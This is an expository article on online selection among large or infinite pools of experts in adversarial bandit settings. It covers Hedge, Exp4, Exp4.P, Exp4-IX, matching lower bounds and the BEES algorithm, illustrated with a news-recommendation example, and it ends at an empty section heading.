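# Online selection from large or infinite pools of experts, models and policies

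## Choosing among experts when most cannot be tried

Online learning is the part of machine learning in which an algorithm makes a series of decisions and learns from the result of each before making the next. A common task is selection, in which the algorithm has a pool of candidates (rules, models, advisers) and should do nearly as well as the best of them without knowing beforehand which one that is. The theory for small pools is old and nearly complete. Selection is harder when the pool is so large, or infinite, that the algorithm can try only a small part of it in the time available.

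In the foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2026), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi contrasts online learning with ordinary statistical learning, where training precedes testing and the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In online learning, the two phases alternate from one data point to the next, and the source of the data need not be random and may even be adversarial.

### The game

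Suppose a news site shows each visitor one recommended article out of ten, and its engineers have thousands of candidate policies for picking that article. One policy looks at the visitor's location, another at what the visitor read last. Twenty features that a policy may use or ignore already give about a million combinations. The articles are the *actions*, the policies are the *experts*, the full set of policies is the *pool*, and the algorithm that chooses is the *learner*. K is the number of actions, N is the number of experts, and T is the number of rounds, or the *horizon*. Here K is 10 and T is 10,000, with one round per visitor.

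Each visitor is one round, and a round runs like this:

1. Every action has a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner cannot see yet. On the news site the reward is 1 for an article that the visitor would click and 0 for any other.
2. Each expert that the learner consults gives its advice, in the form of a probability for every action.
3. The learner combines the advice into probabilities of its own and draws one action from them.
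4. The learner collects the reward of that action and receives some feedback.

*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) places no restriction on where the advice comes from. An expert can be a formula, a trained model or a person, and it can put all its probability on one action. The paper also makes no statistical assumptions about the rewards. Its motivating example is choosing a route for packets through a communication network, where rewards are unlikely to follow any stable distribution. The environment may set the rewards in any way, as long as it fixes them before the game starts. Such an environment is usually called an *oblivious adversary* because it cannot react to what the learner does.

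The learner is judged by its *regret*, which is the total reward of the best expert in hindsight minus the learner's own total. Suppose an expert gives article 3 a probability of 0.7 and article 8 a probability of 0.3, and the visitor would click only on article 8. The expert then earns 0.3 for that round. The benchmark is the largest total that any single expert earns this way over 10,000 visitors, and a regret of 200 means the learner got 200 fewer clicks than the best expert would have. Regret should grow more slowly than T, so that the learner's average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. Because regret is relative to the pool, a learner with no regret still performs badly if all the experts are bad.

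Most bounds limit the *expected* regret, averaged over the learner's random draws. A *high-probability bound* is stricter because it limits the regret itself, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ. Some authors use losses instead of rewards, where a loss is one minus the reward.

Much depends on the feedback in step 4. Under *full information*, the learner sees the rewards of all K actions. Under *bandit feedback*, named after the slot machines called "one-armed bandits", it sees only the reward of the action it took. Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a classifier with ten labels. If the environment reveals the correct label, the learner knows how all ten guesses would have done. If it reveals only whether the guess was right, a wrong guess leaves nine possible labels. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) gives the stock market as an example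 of full information, since the next day's prices show what every portfolio would have earned, and medical treatment as an example of bandit feedback. The news site also gets bandit feedback, because it learns only whether the visitor clicked on the one article it showed out of ten.

### Exponential weights

With full information, the best algorithm in the worst case is a simple one called *exponential weights*, or Hedge. It gives each expert the weight exp(ηG), where G is the expert's total reward so far and η, the *learning rate*, is a small positive number. In each round the learner follows an expert with probability proportional to its weight. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, a good learning rate is about 0.074. An expert that is 10 clicks ahead of another then has about twice its weight, and one 100 clicks ahead has about 1,700 times its weight.

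The proof of the guarantee is short. Let W be the sum of all the weights. Every weight starts at 1, so W starts at N. At the end W is at least as large as the weight of the best expert alone, exp(ηG\*), where G\* is that expert's total reward. In between, a round in which the learner expects a reward of x multiplies W by at most exp(ηx + η²/8); this step is a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma. So after T rounds W is at most N · exp(ηL + η²T/8), where L is the learner's expected total. Combining the two limits on W, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

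G\* − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term grows as η shrinks, because the learner is slower to abandon bad experts, while the second grows with η, because the learner overreacts to noise. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes their sum, and the regret is then at most √((T/2) ln N).

With T = 10,000, that comes to about 186 for 1,000 experts and 263 for a million. Making the pool a thousand times as large means losing 77 more clicks out of 10,000.

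No algorithm can do much better against every environment. Seldin gives an argument in which a fair coin flip sets each expert's reward in each round to 0 or 1. Any learner's expected total reward is then T/2, but the benchmark is the luckiest of the N experts, which for large N and T finishes about √((T/2) ln N) above the average. The upper and lower bounds match even in their constants, which is rare in this field.

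### One reward per round

Exponential weights requires a reward for every expert in every round, which bandit feedback does not provide. The learner can instead treat each expert as a separate arm of a slot machine. For each visitor, the learner picks one expert, follows its recommendation, and credits the result to that expert alone. The best regret that a learner can guarantee this way is of order √(NT) for N experts and T rounds, or about 3,160 for 1,000 experts over 10,000 rounds. For a million experts the formula gives 100,000, which guarantees nothing because the learner can lose at most 10,000 clicks in 10,000 rounds.

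With T = 10,000 rounds divided equally among N = 1,000 arms, a learner can try each arm only ten times. Suppose every arm gives a reward half the time, except one that does so slightly more often. Ten trials per arm cannot reliably reveal an edge smaller than about √(N/T), roughly 0.3 here, and a learner that fails to find the better arm loses that edge in nearly every round.

Auer and colleagues considered this approach and judged its bound "quite weak" for a large pool. The approach wastes most of the information the learner receives. A click on article 3 is evidence in favor of every policy that would have recommended it, and with ten articles and 1,000 policies there may well be a hundred such policies. Auer and colleagues' algorithm, Exp4, gives credit to all of them.

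When spreading credit, the learner must correct for seeing the rewards of its favorite actions far more often than the rest, because raw totals would be biased toward those actions. It does this by dividing each observed reward by the probability of observing it. Say the learner shows article 3 with probability 0.1, and the visitor would click on it. One time in ten, the learner shows the article, sees a reward of 1 and records 1/0.1 = 10. The other nine times it records 0. The average record is 1, which is the true reward. This *importance-weighted estimate* lets the learner run exponential weights as if it had full information.

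These estimates are noisy, however. The estimate in the example has a variance of 9. If the learner shows the article with probability 0.01, it records either 100 or 0, and the variance is 99. Over a hundred such rounds the true total is 100 clicks, but there is a 37% chance that the learner has never shown the article and has recorded a total of zero. Auer and colleagues therefore mix some uniform randomness into the learner's choices to keep every action's probability at or above a set minimum. Without it, a few poor early results could lead the learner to almost stop choosing a good action.

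The noise raises regret less than these figures suggest, because the noisiest estimates belong to actions that the learner rarely takes, and the regret analysis weights each action by its probability. If the learner takes an action with probability p, the mean square of that action's estimate is at most 1/p. Multiplying by the weight p gives at most 1, so the sum over K actions is at most K, compared with at most 1 under full information. Seldin calls this step "the bandit magic". As a result, the bound on regret against the single best action grows only by a factor of √K, from √(2T ln K) to √(2KT ln K) in the simpler forms of the two bounds. For ten articles, it rises from about 215 to about 679.

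### Limits on computation, advice and feedback

If a learner can try only a finite part of a pool, it may be unable to compute all the advice, it may not be allowed to query all of it, or it may see only the result of the advice it followed.

Limited computation is the mildest of these limits, because the information exists and a faster machine could use it. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, point out that the regret of exponential weights scales with the logarithm of N, but its running time scales with N. They studied how much it would help to have an oracle that finds, in a single step, the expert with the best record on any set of past rounds. With this oracle, a learner can bring its average regret down to any small target ε in total time Õ(√N/ε²), where Õ leaves out logarithmic factors. For a million experts, the dependence on N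 falls from a million to about a thousand. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on √N, logarithmic factors aside, unless the experts have further structure. When the losses are linear or convex, for instance, time polynomial in ln N is often enough.

A limit on how many experts the learner can query is harsher, because the learner does not know what an unqueried expert would have recommended. Even a full table of the round's rewards would not show how well that expert would have done. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts* (Meng, Sarkar and Dahleh, 2021) studies a learner that has infinitely many experts but queries only finitely many in each round. Its examples are search advertising, where a company has many bidding schemes with settings to tune, and recommendation systems with many possible features. One observed reward still helps to score all the experts the learner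 does query, since they all choose from the same K actions.

That last advantage disappears when candidates share no actions, and limited feedback then hinders learning the most. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) treats large language models as the experts. In its bandit setting, the learner sends each prompt to one model and can later observe the reward for that model's answer only. This reward is no evidence about the answers other models would have written. The learner also has a budget of only m rounds of feedback, which it uses on the past prompts and models where one more reward would be most informative.

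### Why an infinite pool needs an assumption

Suppose that in each round exactly one of the ten articles, drawn at random, would get a click. One expert in the pool always recommends that article, and all the others recommend articles at random. The good expert's place in the pool is also random, and nothing identifies it in advance.

If the learner consults m of the N experts, the chance that the good one is among them is m/N. No strategy for choosing experts improves this chance, because the advice of bad experts gives no information about which expert is good. If the learner consults a new expert in each of 10,000 rounds from a pool of a million, the chance is 1%. A learner that misses the good expert gets about 1,000 clicks, while the good expert gets 10,000, so the expected regret is at least 0.99 × 9,000, or 8,910. The bound holds even if the learner sees all ten rewards in every round.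 In an infinite pool, N can be arbitrarily large, so the chance can be arbitrarily close to zero.

By contrast, a learner with full information observes all million experts in every round. Each round exposes about nine tenths of the remaining bad experts, so hardly any are left after six or seven rounds. The logarithm in the bound for exponential weights depends on observing every expert.

Even that is not enough for every infinite pool. A pool with one expert for each possible sequence of 10,000 recommendations has 10^10,000 experts. One of them is right every time, while a learner that faces random rewards is right one time in ten. The formula √((T/2) ln N) gives about 10,730 for this pool, which is more than the 10,000 recommendations the learner could get wrong. The difficulty therefore depends on how differently the experts can behave. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin,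 Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) replaces ln N with measures of this difference. For yes-or-no predictions the measure is the *Littlestone dimension* d, the depth of the deepest tree of questions in which every possible path of answers agrees with some expert. If d is finite, even an infinite pool behaves over T rounds like at most (eT)^d experts, and d · ln(eT) replaces ln N. For d = 5 and T = 10,000 that is about 51. The paper's method proves that a good learner exists but does not by itself construct one.

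No measure this simple can exist for pools of separate arms under bandit feedback. In *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) study how many pulls a learner needs to identify a nearly best arm. If each arm's average reward can be anything, pulling one arm gives no information about the others, but known relations between arms can make a pull much more informative. Their example takes an arbitrarily complicated set of arms and adds one more, whose reward encodes the position of the best arm, so that two pulls are enough. The usual kind of dimension, which can be checked on finitely many arms and reward functions, does not reflect the effect of the extra arm, so no such dimension can separate learnable pools from unlearnable ones. Noise can make this kind of shortcut useless, since for some classes of rewards a single exact observation is enough but no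 number of noisy observations is.

A different type of condition does work for noisy rewards, and it generalizes the hidden-expert argument. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) proves that a class of reward functions is learnable in finite time if and only if its *fractional covering number* is finite at every level of tolerance. This number is one over the chance that a randomly drawn arm is nearly best, when the arm is drawn from the best possible distribution and the rewards are the least favorable in the class for that distribution. For one good expert hidden among N, the chance is 1/N and the covering number is N. For an infinite pool without structure, the covering number is infinite.

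Algorithms for infinite pools rely on assumptions to avoid this result, or at least to obtain a bound that depends on how hard the good candidate is to find. The assumption may be an order that puts promising candidates early, enough good candidates for random draws to find one, similarity between candidates, or a known shape for the rewards.

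## Exp4.P for a finite pool of experts

Exp4, introduced by Auer and colleagues, uses each observed reward to update its estimates for many experts. Its regret is low on average but can be much higher in a single run. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues, 2010) introduces Exp4.P, a modification of Exp4 whose regret guarantee holds with high probability. Both algorithms consult all N experts in every round, so the pool must be finite and small enough to make this practical.

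### One round of Exp4

Every expert starts with a weight of 1. When a visitor arrives at the news site, the learner takes four steps:

1. It averages the experts' advice, counting each expert in proportion to its weight. Suppose this gives article 3 a probability of 0.2.
2. It draws one article from the averaged probabilities and shows it. Suppose it draws article 3 and the visitor clicks.
3. It divides the reward by the article's probability, which gives 1/0.2 = 5, and multiplies the result by the probability that each expert had given article 3. An expert that was certain of article 3 gets an estimated reward of 5, one that gave it a probability of 0.7 gets 3.5, and one that gave it no chance gets 0.
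4. It multiplies each expert's weight by exp(η × estimated reward). With a learning rate η of 0.01, the three weights grow by about 5%, 4% and nothing.

Like the estimates for single articles, these are right on average. If the visitor would click only on article 3, the expert that gave it a probability of 0.7 gets an estimate of 3.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.7, the expert's expected reward.

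### The expected regret

The derivation is shortest with losses and without the uniform exploration that Auer and colleagues add. Each expert has weight exp(−ηL), where L is its total estimated loss. As with full information, the proof bounds W, the sum of all the weights, from above and below. W starts at N and ends at no less than exp(−ηL\*), where L\* is the total estimated loss of the best expert.

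In between, let A be the weighted average of the experts' estimated losses in a round, and let B be the weighted average of their squares. Because e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2 for any positive x, the round multiplies W by at most 1 − ηA + η²B/2. Taking logarithms, adding up the rounds and dividing by η gives

(sum of A) − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) · (sum of B).

The left side is an estimate of the regret. A equals the loss the learner has just suffered, because the estimates divide by the probability of the chosen action and the weighted advice adds up to that same probability, so the two cancel. L\* equals the best expert's true loss on average.

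K enters the bound through the squared loss estimates. Suppose the learner draws an action that had probability p, and an expert had given that action probability ξ. The expert's estimated loss is at most ξ/p, and its square is at most ξ/p², since ξ² is no larger than ξ. The weighted average of ξ over the experts is p, so the weighted average of the squares is at most 1/p. As with single actions, an action drawn with probability p then adds at most p · 1/p = 1 to the expected value of B. Summing over the K actions shows that B is at most K on average, however many experts there are. If the learner had credited only the expert it followed, the sum would run over the N experts instead and come to N.

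The expected regret is therefore at most (ln N)/η + ηKT/2. The best η is √(2 ln N / (KT)), which gives a bound of √(2KT ln N). N appears only inside the logarithm because it only sets the starting value of W. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) attributes the two factors to the same sources. For ten articles, 1,000 experts and 100,000 visitors, this bound is about 3,700 clicks, and for a million experts it is about 5,300.

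For the version with rewards, *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) refines the bound to 2.63√(GK ln N), where G is the total reward of the best expert. If the best expert gets 5,000 clicks from the 100,000 visitors, the bound is about 1,550. But the learner needs to know G, or a limit on it, beforehand to set its parameters. The derivation also relies on uniform exploration, but *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that a bound of order √(KT ln N) on the expected regret holds without it.

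### Why a good average is not enough

Regret can be negative, because a learner that switches experts at the right moment can do better than any single expert. An average regret of 3,700 could therefore come from a regret of 23,700 in half the runs and −16,300 in the other half. An engineer who runs the algorithm only once would want to rule out a regret of 23,700.

The noise in the estimates makes such runs possible. Suppose an article's probability has fallen to 0.001. If the learner shows it and the visitor does not click, the learner records a loss of 1/0.001 = 1,000. If the article later becomes the best one, the learner may have to lose about a thousand clicks on other articles before it shows this one often again.

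Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that Exp4's regret can be of order T^(3/4) in such runs, instead of √T. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (2024) notes that the regret of Exp3, which is Exp4 with one expert per action, can grow in proportion to T.

Two simple remedies fail, as Beygelzimer and colleagues show, even when the rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Both remedies drop experts whose records have become implausibly bad and treat the remaining ones equally:

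- **Choose evenly among the actions that any remaining expert recommends.** Suppose one action always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and in each round one random expert out of 1,000 recommends the bad action. Over 10,000 rounds each expert makes only about ten mistakes, so the learner has no reason to drop any of them. Yet the learner takes the bad action half the time and loses about 5,000.
- **Follow a remaining expert at random.** Suppose one expert always recommends an action that pays 1, and more than 2T others recommend actions that pay nothing. With probability above one half, the learner never follows the good expert. It then sees only zeros, which give it no reason to drop anyone, and its regret is T.

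A cruder method does have a high-probability guarantee when contexts and rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The learner first shows random articles for a number of rounds of order T^(2/3), then follows the expert that did best in those rounds. Its regret is of order T^(2/3) · (K ln N)^(1/3), which grows faster than √T.

### How Exp4.P controls a single run

Exp4.P works with rewards and makes two changes to the algorithm. The first is a minimum probability for every action, p_min = √(ln N / (KT)). With ten articles, 1,000 experts and 100,000 visitors, p_min is about 0.0026, so forced exploration across all ten articles takes up about 2.6% of the rounds, or about 2,600 visitors.

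The other change is a *variance bonus* in the weight update. For each expert the learner computes v, the sum over all actions of the probability the expert gave the action divided by the probability the learner gave it. This number is an upper limit on the variance of the expert's estimated reward in that round. The learner then multiplies the expert's weight by

exp[(p_min/2) · (estimated reward + βv)], where β = √(ln(N/δ) / (KT)).

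With δ = 0.05, β is about 0.0031. If the learner shows an expert's recommended article half the time, v = 2 and the expert gets a bonus of about 0.006 per round. If the learner shows the article 1% of the time, v = 100 and the bonus is about 0.31. The bonuses make an expert's weight reflect an upper confidence limit, the highest total reward the expert could plausibly have earned given the noise. An expert whose advice the learner has rarely tested therefore keeps more weight than its estimated reward alone would give it.

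The proof has to show that these upper limits lie above the true totals. The error in an expert's estimated total is a sum of one error per round. These errors are not independent, because the learner's probabilities depend on its earlier draws, but the next error is zero on average whatever has happened so far. A running total with this property is a *martingale*, and the standard example is a gambler's winnings in a series of fair games.

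Freedman's inequality limits how far a martingale is likely to drift, and it does so mainly through the variances of the steps, not the largest step possible. Let S be an expert's true total minus its estimated total, and let V be the sum of the variances, which depends on how the run went. The version that Beygelzimer and colleagues prove lets them fix a guess V′ in advance. If V′ is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

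S ≤ √((e − 2) ln(1/δ)) · (V/√V′ + √V′).

They use V′ = KT. To prove the inequality, they combine S and V into a positive quantity, exp(λS − (e − 2)λ²V) for a suitable small λ, and show that its average is at most 1. The quantity therefore reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives an upper limit on S. The argument requires a limit on how much the learner can underestimate a reward in one round, which is 1. Overestimates can be as large as 1/p_min, about 380 here, but they don't weaken the upper limit on S. To cover all N experts at once, the proof allows each a failure probability of δ/N, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(N/δ).

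Chance plays no part in the rest of the proof, which applies the argument about the sum of the weights to the new update. Let U be the highest upper limit of any expert. In every run, the learner's total reward falls short of U by no more than these amounts:

| Source of the shortfall | At most |
|---|---|
| Forced exploration | √(KT ln N) |
| Squares of the estimated rewards | √(KT ln N) |
| Starting weight of N | 2√(KT ln N) |
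| Width of the confidence limits, and the bonuses | 2√(KT ln(N/δ)) |
| Squares of the bonuses | √(KT ln(N/δ)) |

With probability 1 − δ, U is at least the best expert's true total, so the regret is at most 7√(KT ln(N/δ)). Beygelzimer and colleagues state the constant as 6, but the terms in their proof add up to 7.

Meng and colleagues also found that the original theorem holds in fewer cases than its statement suggests. They give the bound as

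regret ≤ 7√(KT ln(2N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

They have 2N in place of N because they limit the errors in both directions, which their variant Exp4.R needs in order to rank experts. The bound has three conditions:

- **T is at least 4K ln N.** At this value, forced exploration takes up half of all rounds, and for much smaller T the minimum probabilities would add up to more than 1. For ten articles and 1,000 experts the condition requires 277 rounds.
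- **T is at least ln(2N/δ) / ((e − 2)K).** This lets the proof use KT as its guess for the variance. In the example, two rounds are enough.
- **The pool contains a uniform expert, which gives every action probability 1/K.** The estimated rewards of all actions together come to K times this expert's estimated total, so the proof can limit them by KU. An engineer can always add such an expert, which raises N by only one.

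### What the constants mean in practice

For K = 10, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 22,800 clicks over 100,000 visitors (23% of rounds) and 72,000 over a million (7%). Below about 5,200 rounds, the bound exceeds T and guarantees nothing. It falls to 1% of T only after about 52 million rounds.

A further problem is that most visitors to real news sites click on nothing. If the best expert gets a click from 5% of visitors, the regret bound exceeds that expert's total clicks until T reaches about 2.1 million. Before then, a learner could get no clicks and still satisfy the guarantee.

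The constants add up the worst cases of several steps, so the bound is a poor forecast of the regret in an ordinary run. It is more useful for comparing designs. At 100,000 visitors, going from 1,000 experts to a million raises the bound from 22,800 to 29,300, and going from 95% to 99.9% confidence instead raises it to 26,700. Adding actions has a larger effect, since ten times as many articles would multiply the bound by more than three.

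Beygelzimer and colleagues tested Exp4.P on 41 million visits to the Yahoo! front page in May 2009, with about 21 candidate articles at a time. They sorted users into five overlapping groups and made one expert for every way of assigning an article to each group, which gives 21⁵, or about four million, experts. Exp4.P normally stores and updates a weight for every expert, but here each weight is a product of five factors, one per group, so the learner needs only 5 × 21 = 105 numbers.

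The researchers split the visits in two. In the learning part, the algorithm explored and received feedback. In the deployment part, the site showed the article that currently looked best and the algorithm learned nothing. The figures are click rates relative to random choice:

| Algorithm | Learning part | Deployment part |
|---|---|---|
| Exp4.P | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| Exp4 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| A greedier variant of Exp4.P | 1.38 | 1.43 |

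Exp4.P found the best policy of the three but earned the least reward while learning. It therefore did worst on regret, the quantity the theorem bounds, because regret depends on the reward earned during learning. A site that can separate learning from deployment, as this one did, may still prefer Exp4.P.

### Exploration without a forced minimum

With forced exploration, the learner loses clicks even after it has identified the good articles. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) showed that a high-probability bound does not require forced exploration. Its method, called *implicit exploration*, works with losses and changes only how they are estimated. The learner divides an observed loss by p + γ instead of p, where p is the action's probability and γ is a small positive number.

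Neu recommends setting γ to half the learning rate, which is about 0.0019 for ten articles, 1,000 experts and 100,000 visitors. At p = 0.1, a loss of 1 then counts as 9.8 instead of 10. At p = 0.001 it counts as 350 instead of 1,000, and no estimate can exceed about 540. The estimates are too low on average, especially for actions the learner rarely takes. Experts that recommend those actions therefore look slightly better than they are, and the learner returns to them more often.

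The added γ also simplifies the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, no expert's estimated total loss exceeds its true total by more than ln(N/δ)/(2γ). Neu shows this much as in the proof of the Freedman-type inequality, with a positive quantity whose average is at most 1, but needs no separate account of the variance. The resulting algorithm, Exp4-IX, has regret of at most

2√(2KT ln N) + (√(2KT / ln N) + 1) · ln(2/δ)

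with probability at least 1 − δ. It needs no uniform expert, and its settings do not depend on δ, so the same run satisfies the bound at every confidence level. For ten articles, 1,000 experts and δ = 0.05, the bounds compare as follows:

| Visitors | Exp4, on average | Exp4.P, 95% of runs | Exp4-IX, 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 7,200 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,700 | 22,800 | 9,400 |
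| 1,000,000 | 11,800 | 72,100 | 29,800 |

Neu also ran an experiment with ten actions over a million rounds. One action was the best for the first half, then the action that had been the worst became much better than the others. Over 50 runs and a wide range of learning rates, the version with implicit exploration had much lower regret than Exp3.P, which forces exploration. It also adapted to the change more reliably than plain Exp3. In several experiments the new algorithms still took every action roughly √T times, although nothing forced them to. Neu left open whether near-optimal regret requires that much exploration.

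### What no algorithm can beat

For a pool of N experts and K actions, Yevgeny Seldin and Gábor Lugosi proved in 2016 that every algorithm has regret of order √(KT ln N / ln K) or more in some environment. Seldin's textbook explains the construction. In an example with ten articles and 1,000 experts, the visitors arrive in three equal blocks, and each block has its own best article, slightly better than the rest. The pool has one expert for each of the 10³ ways to choose one article per block. The best expert therefore recommends the right article in every block, while the learner has to find it again each time. Finding the best of K articles adds regret of at least about √(KT/3) per block, so the total is at least about √(3KT). This matches the bound because ln 1,000 / ln 10 = 3.

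Satyen Kale improved the upper bound in 2014 from √(KT ln N) to √(KT ln(N/K)), using a different rule for turning estimated losses into weights. For ten articles and 1,000 experts, ignoring constants, the lower bound is 1.7 times √(KT), the old upper bound 2.6 times and Kale's bound 2.1 times, so little was left to gain in practice. The bound for the new rule can also have a worse constant. Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues prove an explicit version of Kale's bound in *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024), and for 100,000 visitors it comes to about 8,500, compared with 3,700 for Exp4.

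The same paper showed that √(KT ln(N/K)) is the best possible rate in a harder game, where the learner picks an expert before seeing any advice and the environment draws an action from that expert's probabilities. The learner then sees the advice of only those experts that might have chosen the same action. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conjectured that a learner in the standard game could not do better, even though it has more information.

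*A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) closed this gap with a lower bound of order √(KT ln(N/K)) for the standard game, whenever N is at least 2K and T is at least K ln(N/K). The proof divides the experts into about K/2 groups and gives each group its own two actions, exactly one of which is right in any round. All the experts guess at random except one, who is right with probability ½ + ε. The learner must at least find that expert's group to compete with the expert.

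Taking either action in a group reveals how all its experts did. But in a group of n random guessers, the luckiest one also looks better than chance, so the learner needs on the order of (ln n)/ε² observations to tell whether a group contains the good expert. It has about K/2 groups to check. If ε is about √(K ln(N/K) / T), the search takes more than T rounds, and the learner loses about ε per round, or √(KT ln(N/K)) in total.

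The proof relies on an adaptive adversary, which can react to the learner's past choices. This adversary changes a group's advice only after the learner has taken one of that group's actions, so the learner gains nothing by waiting for more revealing advice. Chase and colleagues conjecture the same rate for an oblivious adversary. The best bound they list in this setting is still that of Seldin and Lugosi.

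High-probability bounds also depend on whether the adversary is oblivious or adaptive. With K separate actions and no experts, the best possible regret rate against an oblivious adversary is √(KT ln(1/δ)). *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026) proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(KT ln(K/δ)) against an adaptive adversary.

All these lower bounds are for the worst possible pool, in which the experts disagree as much as they can. A learner can do better when the experts agree more. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give an algorithm whose bound replaces K with a measure of how much the experts' advice differs, averaged over the rounds. The measure is 0 if all the experts give the same advice, 1 if they split between two articles and each recommends one with certainty, and never more than K − 1. The bound has a constant factor above 100,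 so it is more useful for showing how regret grows than for predicting its size.

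## Best Expert Search for an infinite list of experts

Exp4.P consults every expert in every round, so it cannot run on an infinite pool. Meng and colleagues asked whether a learner can do nearly as well as the best expert in such a pool while consulting only finitely many experts per round. Their pool is *countably infinite*, which means one can number the experts 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. A news site's engineers could number its policies this way by sorting them by code length, shortest first. The learner knows the order but not i\*, the position of the best expert.

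With unlimited computation, Exp4 could handle an infinite list of experts. It normally gives all experts the same starting weight, which is impossible for infinitely many, but the weights can instead decrease down the list. For example, weights of 1/(i(i+1)) for position i add up to 1. The expert at position 9 then starts with a weight of 1/90, as if it were one of 90 equally weighted experts, so ln 90 ≈ 4.5 replaces ln N in the bound on regret against that expert. For ten articles and a million visitors, a learner with the right learning rate would have an expected regret of at most about 9,500 clicks. However, as Meng and colleagues point out, this version of Exp4 needs advice from infinitely many experts in every round. A practical algorithm has to consult fewer, which accounts for most of its regret beyond those 9,500 clicks.

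### How BEES works

Meng and colleagues call their algorithm Best Expert Search, or BEES. It consults a first stretch of the list and lengthens that stretch over time. The game is a series of *epochs*, and in epoch l the learner does the following:

1. It takes the first c·2^(αl) experts on the list.
2. It runs a variant of Exp4.P on them for C·2^l rounds, with fresh weights.
3. It discards the weights and moves on to epoch l + 1.

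The positive integer c sets the size of the first pools, C sets the length of the epochs, and α sets how fast the pool grows compared with the epochs. The variant is Exp4.R, which has the regret bound 7√(KT ln(2N/δ)) given earlier. With L epochs, each gets a failure probability of δ/L, so all their bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

The guarantee requires an epoch with a pool of N experts to last at least 4K ln N rounds. The number of rounds doubles from each epoch to the next while ln N grows by a fixed amount, so a C large enough for the first few epochs is large enough for all of them. Meng and colleagues suggest C = αK ln(16c⁴/δ), rounded up. Every pool must also contain the uniform expert, which an engineer can ensure by putting it first in the list.

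For ten articles, α = c = 1 and δ = 0.05, this gives C = 58, and the game starts like this:

| Epoch | Experts consulted | Rounds in the epoch | Rounds already played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 116 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 232 | 116 |
| 3 | 8 | 464 | 348 |
| 4 | 16 | 928 | 812 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,856 | 1,740 |

If the best expert is ninth on the list, it enters in epoch 4, after 812 rounds.

### The bound and its proof

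With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of BEES is less than

20√(αK(T + 2C) · ln(cL(2 + T/C)/δ)) + 2C(i\*/c)^(1/α).

With the suggested C, the regret bound is Õ((i\*)^(1/α)·K + √(αKT)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term bounds the regret from the rounds before i\* joins the pool. The second bounds the regret within epochs, measured against the best expert in each epoch's pool. The proof bounds the two separately and adds them.

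In epoch l, which has N_l experts and T_l rounds, the learner's regret against the best of those experts is at most 7√(K·T_l·ln(2N_l·L/δ)). The logarithm is largest in the last epoch, so the proof uses that value for every epoch, which leaves only the sum of the √T_l. Each epoch is twice as long as the one before, so each √T_l is √2 times the previous one, and the sum is at most 2.42√(T + 2C). Multiplying by 7 gives a constant of about 17, which later simplifications raise to 20. The α under the square root comes from the size of the last pool, c·2^(αL), whose logarithm grows in proportion to α.

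Discarding the weights only raises the factor of √T for a single run of T rounds to about 2.4√T for BEES, because most of the rounds belong to the last few epochs.

**Late entry of i\*.** Let L′ be the last epoch without i\*. The pool in that epoch had c·2^(αL′) experts, which is fewer than i\*, so 2^L′ < (i\*/c)^(1/α). The epochs up to and including L′ contain C(2 + 4 + … + 2^L′) < 2C·2^L′ < 2C(i\*/c)^(1/α) rounds, and the learner can fall behind i\* by at most 1 in each. Once i\* has joined, the best expert in each epoch's pool earns at least as much as i\* during that epoch, so a learner that keeps up with the best expert also keeps up with i\*.

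In the example, the entry cost is at most 2 × 58 × 9 = 1,044 clicks, compared with the 812 rounds that actually pass. Half of the difference comes from rounding 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 up to 16 in the proof, and the other half from replacing 8, the size of the last pool without i\*, with i\* = 9.

### What the parameters do

Regret within epochs makes up by far the larger part of the bound in this example. The bound first falls below T after about 50,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing before then. For a million rounds it is about 249,000 clicks, or 25% of the rounds, and for ten million it is 8.5%. The entry term of 1,044 is negligible at that scale.

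A larger α brings later experts in sooner. With α = 2, C doubles to 116 and the pools have 4, 16, 64 experts and so on, so the ninth expert enters after 232 rounds instead of 812. The bound on the regret from its late entry falls to 696. But over a million rounds the bound on the regret within epochs rises from about 248,000 to 341,000, so the larger α improves the total bound only if i\* is above about 870. The last pool also grows to nearly 17 million experts. Meng and colleagues note that the best α depends on the unknown i\* and that one can set it to 1.

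The suggested C is larger than the proof requires. With α = c = 1 and ten articles, C = 14 already satisfies its conditions. The ninth expert then enters after 196 rounds, and its entry cost is at most 252. The smaller C again requires more computation, because with shorter epochs the learner reaches large pools sooner. After a million rounds it would be consulting 32,768 experts instead of 8,192.

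### How far down the list the best expert can be

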